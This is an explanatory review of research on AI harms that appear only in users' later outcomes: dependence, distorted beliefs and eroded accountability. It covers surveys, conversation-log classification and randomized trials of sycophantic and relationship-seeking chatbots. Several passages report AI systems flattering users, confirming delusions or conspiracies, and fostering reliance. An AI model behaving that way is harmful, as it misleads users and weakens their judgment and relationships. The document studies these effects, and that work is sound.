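# Measuring AI alignment failures that appear only in what users later do

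## Why some failures do not show in any single output

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers look for failures mainly through output-level evaluation, in which a person or another AI model scores individual answers or conversations for qualities such as accuracy and honesty. This method works well for faults in the text itself, such as an invented citation or instructions for making a weapon. Other harms appear only in what people do later. A user may come to depend on a chatbot, hold distorted beliefs, or stop checking work they are responsible for, even though every reply they read was acceptable. Detecting these harms requires measuring downstream outcomes, which are what a person does, believes or can do after using the system. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that psychologists and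 researchers in human-computer interaction have led this work so far, and urge their own field, language technology, to join in and to treat a language model as an intervention with measurable effects on people.

Suppose two newly promoted managers, Ruth and Daniel, consult the same chatbot about their staff for six months. They ask about the same things, such as how to word a critical review or whether to grant an awkward request for leave, and they get the same sound advice. Ruth weighs each suggestion against her own view, sometimes tries it on a colleague, and by the sixth month handles most cases without asking. Daniel just copies the suggestions. By the sixth month he doesn't answer his team until he has consulted the chatbot, and when an employee asks why he refused her request, he can't give a reason. A grader who scores the advice would give it the same marks in both cases.

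In practice the two records would become different over time, because Daniel would ask more and Ruth would ask less. A reader of the logs could infer only a little from this, because Ruth may have learned something or lost interest, and Daniel may simply have more staff.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, then quizzed them on it without AI. Some had a chat assistant that could write the full, correct code on request. Four of them had it write everything and pasted in the result, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked follow-up questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. Shen and Tamkin remark that the two ways of working look nearly the same. Six people are far too few to establish the size of the gap, and they chose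 how to work, so the better scorers may just have been more motivated. But the code the assistant wrote was no worse for the people who learned little from it.

### From outputs to outcomes

A developer choosing between two models, A and B, wants one quantity: the average outcome if people use A, minus the average outcome if the same people use B. In symbols,

Δ = E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)]

where Y(A) is the outcome a given person would have after using model A, Y(B) is the same person's outcome after using model B, and E stands for the average over people.

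*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the work a person produces with AI from the person's state afterwards, including their skill, judgment, reliance and biases. Both depend on the person, the AI system, how it gives help and the setting, but in different ways, so a good result does not determine the state the person is left in. The paper defines the effect of a history of AI use as the difference between the person's later state after that history and their state after some other history. The other history could involve no AI, a different model, or the same model giving hints instead of answers. A simple before-and-after comparison is not enough to measure this effect, because people also change without AI, through practice, fatigue and forgetting.

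An output score measures the text a model produces, but the outcome also depends on how people respond to that text. Suppose that, compared with model B, model A's replies raise later unaided performance by 10 points for people who check them and lower it by 10 points for people who do not. If 80% of users check, A is better by 6 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If 20% check, A is worse by 6 points. The text is the same in both cases, so any score of it is too. An evaluator therefore cannot work out the difference in users' later performance from the score without also knowing how people respond.

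Similar amounts of text can also mean different things depending on the period they cover. Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Within one conversation this may be curiosity about the subject, but over ten weekly sessions it may point to a worsening condition. An assistant's replies also affect what users write next. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading. Over many sessions the assistant may keep endorsing the same account, which the user's next question already assumes. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it is common. They call the mistake of ignoring such histories "trajectory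 neglect". One form of it is concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable.

### Can a test of outputs ever be enough?

Tests of outputs can still be enough in some cases. The managers' example shows that text does not determine what happens to one person, but developers mostly need averages, and people's average reaction can be regular enough to learn. If researchers had established how much a certain kind of reply shifts people's beliefs, and the relation held across models and users, a grader could count such replies and predict the harm. A quick measurement that predicts a slow outcome is called a surrogate measure, and medicine uses many of them. Graders can also object to some replies without a follow-up study, such as one that tells a frightened user that the government is following him.

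There is good evidence that output tests need checking against people before anyone uses them to draw conclusions about people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. They randomly assigned each person either to consult one of three language models or to use whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without an assigned model did better than that. Much of the gap arose because users often left out symptoms when describing the scenario. Even more of it arose after the models replied, because they mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters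 of conversations, but many users did not include it in their own answers.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. Language models simulating patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may be smaller with current ones. The study also covers only a single sitting. Over months, people have more chances to respond in ways that a test of the text did not anticipate, so prediction is probably no easier.

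Some people who build output tests acknowledge that the tests need to be supplemented with evidence about users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable social behaviour in chatbots, covers conversations of at most five turns, and its discussion of limitations calls for studies of real users over time to observe attachment and dependence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses longer, adaptive conversations but still calls for relating the graded behaviours to validated human outcomes. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) goes a little further, arguing that when a system adapts to each user, a simulated audit may produce outputs that no real user ever sees and miss the ones that harm users.

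A sceptic could object that graders already catch the replies that cause these failures. Anthropic tests its Claude models for sycophantic replies, which agree with or affirm users whether or not they are right, and describes how it has reduced them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people. If graders can find such replies and training can remove them, there seems to be little reason to wait months to count the users who were misled.

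Some flattery is obvious from the reply alone, and a developer should fix those cases at once. But grading replies has two weaknesses as a general method. First, without evidence from experiments on people, a grader does not know which features of a reply to penalize, or how heavily. Sycophancy was recognized as a cause of these failures partly through such experiments. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on optimizing language models for well-being, cites a study in which sycophantic models lowered users' prosocial intentions and raised their dependence. Second, some harms come from replies that have nothing wrong with them. The programmers who learned least received the working code they had asked for, so a grader looking for defects would have found none.

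### Alignment myopia

Training, like testing, misses effects that appear after a session ends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. People make these comparisons within a session, so what happens to the user afterwards can't influence them. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) use "alignment myopia" to describe the resulting narrow focus on immediate preferences, with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They contrast immediate benefits with later harms in four areas of life. A chatbot can reduce mental effort now but weaken recall and expertise later. It can relieve loneliness but make people less tolerant of friction with other humans. It can soothe someone but leave them less resilient.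 It can also offer a judgment-free place to explore an identity but, with long use, erode trust in one's own intuition.

According to Anderson and colleagues, developers do not simply train on later results because that feedback is sparse and noisy, so they rely on more plentiful signals. If a user regrets a decision three months on, it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies contributed. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one opt-in mode optimized and evaluated for long-term well-being, using outcomes such as reduced regret, sustained progress toward goals and more accurate beliefs.

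Denton and colleagues add a warning from recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for a feed. Platforms that moved beyond counting clicks mostly adopted retention (whether people keep coming back) as their sign of long-term value. But users who cannot stop also keep coming back, so retention alone cannot separate benefit from dependence, even when measured over a year.

These position papers make a good case that developers are not looking for such failures. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics measures, supports that case with its finding that many of the measures are taken at a single point in time. The position papers do not establish how much harm there is. Denton and colleagues draw on studies that vary widely in strength, and they acknowledge that model behaviour is not the only cause of the risks they list.

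### What would reveal each failure

Three failures recur in this literature, each with its own signs in behaviour. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces abilities or relationships they want to keep. Distorted beliefs are false or unjustified convictions that the system helped to create or strengthen. Eroded accountability means that people do less to check, understand and answer for work or decisions that involved an AI.

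| Failure | How each reply may look | Behaviour that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Prompt, warm and useful | The person tries to cut down and cannot, loses an ability they meant to keep, or drifts away from friends they value |
| Distorted beliefs | Sympathetic, with a plausible reading of events | The person grows surer of something false, acts on it, or dismisses good evidence against it |
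| Eroded accountability | Competent and mostly correct | The person approves work unread, misses an error they could have caught, or cannot explain a decision they signed |

People who perform worse without AI have not necessarily lost any skill. Anyone does worse without a useful tool, as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore distinguish two comparisons. Comparing a person's work with and without AI shows how much the tool currently contributes. To learn whether using the tool has changed the person, researchers must compare people with different histories of use, all working without it.

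### When a changed habit is a failure

People ask for advice in order to change what they do, so a change in behavior is not by itself evidence of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS, a real loss of skill that they do not count as harm. In their account, an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Losing a skill matters only if the person needed it to prevent one of these effects. Harm can also occur without any loss of skill. If someone short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest and submits a draft that misstates their position, they have acted against their values even though they could have written the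 comment accurately themselves.

Applying this to actual users requires some way of finding out what they value, and the candidates give different answers.

The most natural standard to start with is the user's own goals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, observes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that the situation differs if they have said they want to improve. By this standard, the programmers' low quiz scores are a failure only for those who wanted to learn the library or whose job required it. But goals conflict and change over months, and a chatbot may help change them. Recording users' goals at the start of a study partly addresses these problems.

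Awareness is a weaker test. It matters because a person who does not know how far a system has shaped their opinion cannot correct for it. But the smoker mentioned by Anderson and colleagues, who enjoys smoking and despises the habit, is aware of everything relevant, and many harmless habits go unnoticed.

Later endorsement judges an interaction by what the user thinks of it on looking back. Anthropic uses a version of this standard, defining acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". The standard respects people who have sensibly decided to hand a task over, and it avoids having researchers decide how others should live. It fails when the harm has affected the user's judgment. For example, a man whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a prophet will endorse the conversations. For factual beliefs, accuracy therefore has to count regardless of what the user says.

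None of the three settles questions of accountability, because other people's interests are also at stake. A bridge engineer may be glad to have stopped reading the safety calculations she signs, and may still be glad after reflection. But the people who use the bridge also have a claim, so the standard has to come from her role. Denton and colleagues argue more generally that developers must state whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and by which values. Researchers should therefore write down before a study which change they will count as harm, and for whom.

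### Separating cause from coincidence

Even when people agree that a user was harmed, the AI may not have caused the harm. Li and colleagues note that if a user becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Some other factor may also influence both how people use a system and how they fare, which is called confounding. In a four-week study, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different chatbot modes and conversation types. They found no significant effects of the assignment, according to the updated report that Li and colleagues describe. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, the study does not establish that heavier use caused those outcomes.

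Randomization removes this problem because no one person has to live through both histories. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets which version of a treatment, and each resulting group is called an arm. The arms are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so the difference between their average later outcomes estimates Δ. An average can still hide harm to a minority, as in the example of users who check and users who do not.

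In their main comparison, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to a group with AI and 26 to a group without it. The group without AI scored an average of 4.15 points higher on a 27-point quiz. Whether that difference is large depends on how much people's scores vary anyway, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, which was about 5.6 points here. The result, 0.74, is the effect size. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI outscored about 77% of those who had it.

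A different group of 52 people would have produced a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. Based on the figures above, the interval runs from about 1 point to about 7. It excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true loss could be slight or severe. The study also compared AI with no AI over a single session, which is quite different from comparing two models over months.

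If the interval had run from −1 to 7, many readers would have concluded that there was no harm. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues object to that reading because such a result is compatible with both no effect and a large one. To conclude that a model leaves people's skills intact, researchers have to decide in advance the largest loss they would consider negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

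## Starting with surveys and conversation logs

A randomized trial of two models takes months. Before paying for one, researchers need to know which outcome to measure, how common it is and which users to recruit. They can learn much of this from surveys, which cost little per person, and from conversations the system has already stored. Researchers can use these sources to estimate how many users report a problem, find the groups where it is concentrated and follow it over time. They can also find evidence against some hypotheses. For example, if people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day were no lonelier than anyone else, it would be less likely that heavy use makes most people lonely, though it still could if heavy users had been unusually sociable to begin with. Surveys and logs usually can't establish that the AI caused the problems they reveal.

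### Choosing an instrument

The right method depends on what researchers want to know about someone like Daniel, the manager who would no longer answer his team without consulting a chatbot first.

| Instrument | What it could reveal about Daniel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validated scale: a fixed set of questions that researchers have already tested on many people | Whether he is lonelier or less satisfied than people of his age in general | Older scales contain nothing about AI |
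| Repeated survey: the same questions to the same people, months apart | Whether his confidence in his own judgment has fallen since March | Many people do not answer the second time |
| Daily prompts: one or two questions on his phone each day for a week or more | Whether he feels worse on days when he uses the chatbot more | Prompts are tiresome, and may themselves change how he uses it |
| Usage records | When he used the chatbot, for how long and for what | They omit other chatbots and everything he does afterwards |

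Asking people questions every day is a good way to study moods, which they remember badly after a week, but a poor way to study a skill that declines over a year. For slow outcomes, a repeated survey is better, ideally one built from a validated scale so that researchers can compare the answers with those of people outside the study.

Reported and recorded behaviour often differ. Daniel may write that he asks the chatbot "a few times a week" when the log contains forty conversations. The log can also be inaccurate, since it leaves out the second chatbot he uses at home and may count a window he left open over lunch. Random errors in measuring use usually make a real relationship between use and an outcome look weaker. Errors that depend on the outcome are worse. If unhappy users overestimate their hours and contented users do not, reported use will correlate with unhappiness even when real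 use does not.

It therefore makes sense to use records to measure how much people use AI, and to ask them about their own state. In its June report on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) matched people's survey answers to how they used its model Claude. The people who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take over more of their tasks within a year. They were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security, which the logs alone would not have shown.

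### Reliability and validity

Scores on any scale vary partly because people differ and partly because of noise, such as a bad mood on the day or a misread question. Reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences:

reliability = V(true) / (V(true) + V(noise))

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A single question might have a reliability of 0.5. Averaging several questions helps because their noise partly cancels. With k equally good questions, each of reliability r, the average has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so four questions at 0.5 reach 0.8.

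Noisy measurements make two quantities seem less closely related than they are. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities go together. The correlation researchers observe is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose dependence and loneliness truly correlate at 0.30. If researchers measure dependence with a reliability of 0.8, and loneliness with a single question that has a reliability of 0.5, they should expect to find a correlation of only about 0.19.

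Change in one person is even harder to measure. Suppose a scale has a reliability of 0.8 in both March and September, and its scores in the two months correlate at 0.7. If the spread of scores stays the same, the reliability of each person's change is (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or about 0.33. The noise averages out over hundreds of people, so the survey can still estimate the average change well, but it is a poor guide to which users changed.

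A reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. Hours of use are easy to count consistently, but a translator might work with a chatbot all day and give it up without difficulty, so hours don't measure dependence. Validity is the degree to which scores reflect what researchers want to measure. Researchers test it against independent evidence, such as whether people who score high on a dependence scale find a week without the system harder than people who score low. Questions about failed attempts to cut down are likely to predict that difficulty better than questions about enjoyment.

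### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their definition of disempowerment depends partly on what a person values, which a transcript rarely reveals, so they measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls access to prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their own health. A doctor always has the potential to disempower patients, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor acts.

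A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three dimensions. Reality distortion potential is mild if the assistant lets a minor factual error pass and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information. Value judgment distortion potential is severe when a user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI, and action distortion potential is severe when a user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. The reality distortion rating depends mainly on the assistant's replies, so it is close to an output-level evaluation of a whole conversation.

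Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. They calculate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

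Rates this low are sensitive to classifier mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 1.3 million conversations are severe, and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will produce about 1,300 false alarms, more than all the real cases. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one severity level. This is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The initial screening kept almost 90% of relevant conversations, so it also missed some real cases. The rough size of the rates is probably more trustworthy than the exact figures.

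It is also unclear how many people the rates represent. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random across conversations, about a third of people who have ten conversations a week, or about 520 a year, would encounter it at least once a year. If a small group accounts for most of the cases, nearly everyone else would never encounter it. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which is true because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. For the same reason, they could not see whether a user's beliefs shifted from week to week, although the potential for reality distortion grew within conversations in most of the groups of conversations they examined for it.

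### From potential to harm

A conversation with severe potential for harm may cause none. For example, a user can ask Claude for a complete script for a difficult talk with his sister, then ignore it. Harm can also follow a conversation that looked harmless, such as when a user acts on ordinary advice, regrets it, and never returns to say so.

Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for signs within conversations that users had adopted a false belief or acted against their values, cases they call "actualized". They found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100, and of actualized action distortion in 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600. Some users wrote that the AI had opened their eyes to a conspiracy, and appeared to cancel subscriptions or end relationships as a result. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say it did not sound like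 them. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since people may not realize they have acted against their values, and those who do may not return to tell the chatbot. That is reasonable if the signs are accurate, but Anthropic describes them as evidence rather than confirmation, and no one contacted the users to check.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to these problems. Among conversations that users shared with Anthropic by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or drafts in ways that conflicted with their values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore catch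 some messages that users regretted sending but miss most cases of false beliefs. People who rate conversations may not be typical, so the gap could be larger or smaller among users in general.

In the same feedback data, moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why, but suggests that better models may give users fewer ordinary failures to report. Suppose that 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about broken code and 2 cases of disempowerment potential. If the code improves and users no longer submit those 50 complaints, the same 2 cases make up 4% of rated conversations instead of 2%. A developer tracking such a rate over time would do better to use a random sample of all conversations.

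### When a small group is affected

In 2025, OpenAI combined conversation logs with surveys. Its researchers ran automated classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions to look for signs of empathy, affection or support, and asked some users how they felt about the chatbot. According to OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the vast majority of the conversations contained no such signs. But emotional exchanges made up a large part of ChatGPT use for a small group of heavy users of the voice feature, who were also more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend.

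An average can hide a concentrated effect of this kind. If wellbeing falls by a full standard deviation for 1 user in 200 and nobody else changes, the average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations, which almost no survey could detect. To address this, OpenAI studied heavy users separately, defining them as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in voice mode on a given day. This makes rare behaviour easier to find, but it complicates following these users over time, because some will have had one unusual day and their use will tend to fall afterwards whatever the developer does.

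Regarding a chatbot as a friend is not harmful in itself, and the survey could not establish how the friendship affected anyone. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab also acknowledge that people's reports may not reflect how they really feel and that the classifiers miss nuances.

### Asking Claude users twice

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and researchers matched the answers to records of how people used Claude. They also measured "intentionality", meaning how far people used AI on purpose and felt in control of it.

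*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that minutes, active days and number of conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Intentionality correlated with all of them, at 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here ranges from about 3% for life satisfaction to about 13% for self-knowledge.

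This comparison somewhat favours intentionality, because the amount of use came from records, whereas intentionality came from the same questionnaire as wellbeing, and some people give high marks to everything. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long Chinese summary of the study, describes an adjustment for this habit. Intentionality's links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear after the adjustment, while its links with capability and life satisfaction weakened. The questions also overlap. Someone who says that using AI is a considered choice is also likely to say they rely on their own judgment when making decisions, which was one of the self-knowledge items.

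Capability was the only one of the four to change significantly. Among people who answered twice, it fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 9 people in 100 marking themselves a full point lower while everyone else stayed the same. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it fell by 0.27. A quarter of that age group also described at least one skill that had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

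The measure does not show that Claude erodes skills, because Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. In interviews with 535 users, people who had handed a skill to AI or felt one declining did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that they may now count what the AI can do as part of their own ability. If so, a high score partly reflects confidence in the tool, and the meaning of the question may change as people get used to the tool. The largest fall was on an item about continually gaining knowledge and skills, so people may have felt that they were learning more slowly rather than losing skills they already had. A test without AI seems worth running, because 69% of the interview descriptions of newly acquired skills involved reliance on AI, compared with 39% of the descriptions of existing skills that had improved.

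The relationships measure may also have missed a change. Its average did not change significantly over the six months, yet 7% of the 578 people interviewed about relationships said they had started asking AI for help they would once have asked other people for. They may be content with this, but researchers who want to know whether AI is replacing help from other people need to ask about it directly.

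### What 28% follow-up permits

Only 28% of the March participants answered in September. The 0.09-point fall in capability compares the same people at two dates, so a change in who answered did not cause it. But it describes only the people who came back. If those who did not return had gained an average of 0.04 points, the average for the full March group would not have changed. If their scores had fallen further than those of the people who returned, perhaps because discouraged people ignore surveys, the full group's decline would be larger than 0.09.

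Researchers can compare the March answers of people who returned with those of people who did not. Similar answers would be reassuring, but the two groups could still have diverged after March. The study also had no comparison group of people who do not use Claude, and many young people start school or a new job in September. Huxiu reports that changes in Claude use did not explain the decline. The study therefore provides a good reason to test young users' skills, but little basis for estimating Claude's effect on them.

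Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera (quoted in Faisal) that Anthropic could fairly easily have used validated scales instead of writing its own questions. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed out Anthropic's conflict of interest but thought the results matched what he had seen. Independent researchers could reduce the conflict of interest if they had the data. Anthropic has run a pilot in which teams at Stanford and Oxford each had about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations analysed.

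### How lonely users can make a chatbot look harmful

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, that 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a companion chatbot, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Then 80 lonely people and 80 others use it, so half of all users are lonely. Of the 840 people who do not use it, 120 are lonely, or 14%. A survey taken on one day would show that users are three and a half times as likely to be lonely as non-users, and a newspaper could easily report this as harm caused by chatbots.

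A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can test both directions. In a simple version, researchers estimate two equations together:

loneliness next time = a × loneliness now + b × chatbot use now + other influences

chatbot use next time = c × chatbot use now + d × loneliness now + other influences

If chatbots make people lonelier, b should be positive. If loneliness drives people to chatbots, d should be. Both can be true at once.

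Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

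The two measures may capture different things. Someone can feel more isolated this month while having the same friends. A small effect may also take more than a year to show up in a slow-moving measure, so the second result does not rule out that chatbots harm social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. PsyPost notes that all the findings rest on self-reports.

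Noise in a single question can also create a false effect in a panel. Suppose that nobody's loneliness in the group of 1,000 changes between March and September, but that people answer a yes-or-no question about it wrongly 20% of the time. Some lonely people will say in March that they are not lonely, and they will make up a larger share of chatbot users than of non-users, because lonely people use chatbots more. Of the users who said in March that they were not lonely, 32% will say in September that they are, compared with 22% of the non-users who gave the same answer in March. Chatbot users will seem more likely to become lonely, although nobody has changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking several questions, or by comparing each person with their own average over several surveys, which works much better with four surveys than with two.

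### Sustained use of companion chatbots

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. They reached 439 of those users again after an average of 12 months. They measured wellbeing with the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, a validated scale. They measured engagement by how far the chatbot was part of users' daily lives, how much users relied on it for companionship, and how much they confided in it.

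People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start also tended to use it more intensively a year later, and to confide in it more. Early engagement had no significant direct link with later wellbeing once the researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing and later engagement. The link was indirect, through engagement at the second survey. People who were more engaged then spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

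Researchers estimate the size of such a path by multiplying its steps. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. The product is a fall in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is very small for an average user.

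Zhang and colleagues consider their results consistent with chatbots displacing human company. However, they measured later engagement, time with others and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the data don't show which changed first. Suppose a user's closest friends move away in the spring. By the autumn he sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to the chatbot more. His answers would fit the displacement account even if the chatbot had only kept him company. Controlling for his wellbeing a year earlier would not rule this out, because his friends left after that survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports a related result from the same laboratory, that users with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower wellbeing. This result could also arise because people turn to chatbots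 when they are already struggling.

A third survey would let researchers test whether engagement at the first survey predicts less time with others at the second, and whether that predicts lower wellbeing at the third. But an event between two surveys could still affect all of them. Random assignment addresses this problem directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, so that their existing loneliness could not determine who stopped for longer.

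## Assigning people to different model behaviour for several weeks

Trials in which people stop using AI can show whether it affects them, but developers usually face a narrower choice, such as whether to make the next model warmer or have it agree with users less often. To test the effects of such a choice, researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a model and follow them for several weeks. Three large trials have done this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful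 and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how readily a model affirmed people who asked it for personal advice.

| Trial | People | Schedule | What chance decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Daily for four weeks, for as long as they liked above a minimum | Text or one of two voices; personal, impersonal or open topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Every weekday for four weeks, 5 to 10 minutes | Five levels of relationship-seeking; emotional or political topics; memory of earlier conversations or none |
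| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations over three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI |

Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 other people for a single conversation, to compare one exposure with a month of them.

### Choosing a behaviour

The assigned behaviour has to be specific enough that a person reading two replies can tell which one has more of it. "More personality" is too vague. Kirk and colleagues define relationship-seeking as a set of cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, along with signs of growing personal investment in the user. Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning. If a man writes that he will skip his sister's wedding because of a quarrel, a sycophantic reply might praise him for protecting his peace. A neutral reply would describe how he and his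 sister might each see the situation, and a challenging one would ask whether he'll regret it in ten years.

The behaviour that a study varies also has to be a plausible cause of the outcome. A company worried about managers like Daniel, who stopped deciding anything without the chatbot, could vary whether the chatbot answers at once or first asks the manager what he thinks. The company would learn little by varying the chatbot's warmth.

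### Prompts and steering vectors

The easiest way to change a model's behaviour is a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation and the user normally doesn't see. Ibrahim and colleagues used prompts with GPT-4o and kept the instructions on tone and formatting identical in every arm. The neutral version took more work than the sycophantic one because language models tend to agree with users anyway. The model first wrote a reply without being told which stance to take, and a second call to a language model then removed any remaining validation. For the challenging version, the researchers added a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning.

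Researchers can use prompts to change the behaviour of models whose internals they can't access. But the difference between "be fairly warm" and "be very warm" may be large in one model and tiny in another, and a user can often get the model to stop following its instructions.

Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms in a series of layers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer:

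h′ = h + λv

where h is the original list, v is the steering vector and λ is a number that sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal. To find v, the researchers started from almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one in the same context. An optimization procedure then adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. They trained 32 such vectors on two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model and chose one that changed the behaviour strongly at little cost in coherence. Participants got versions with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

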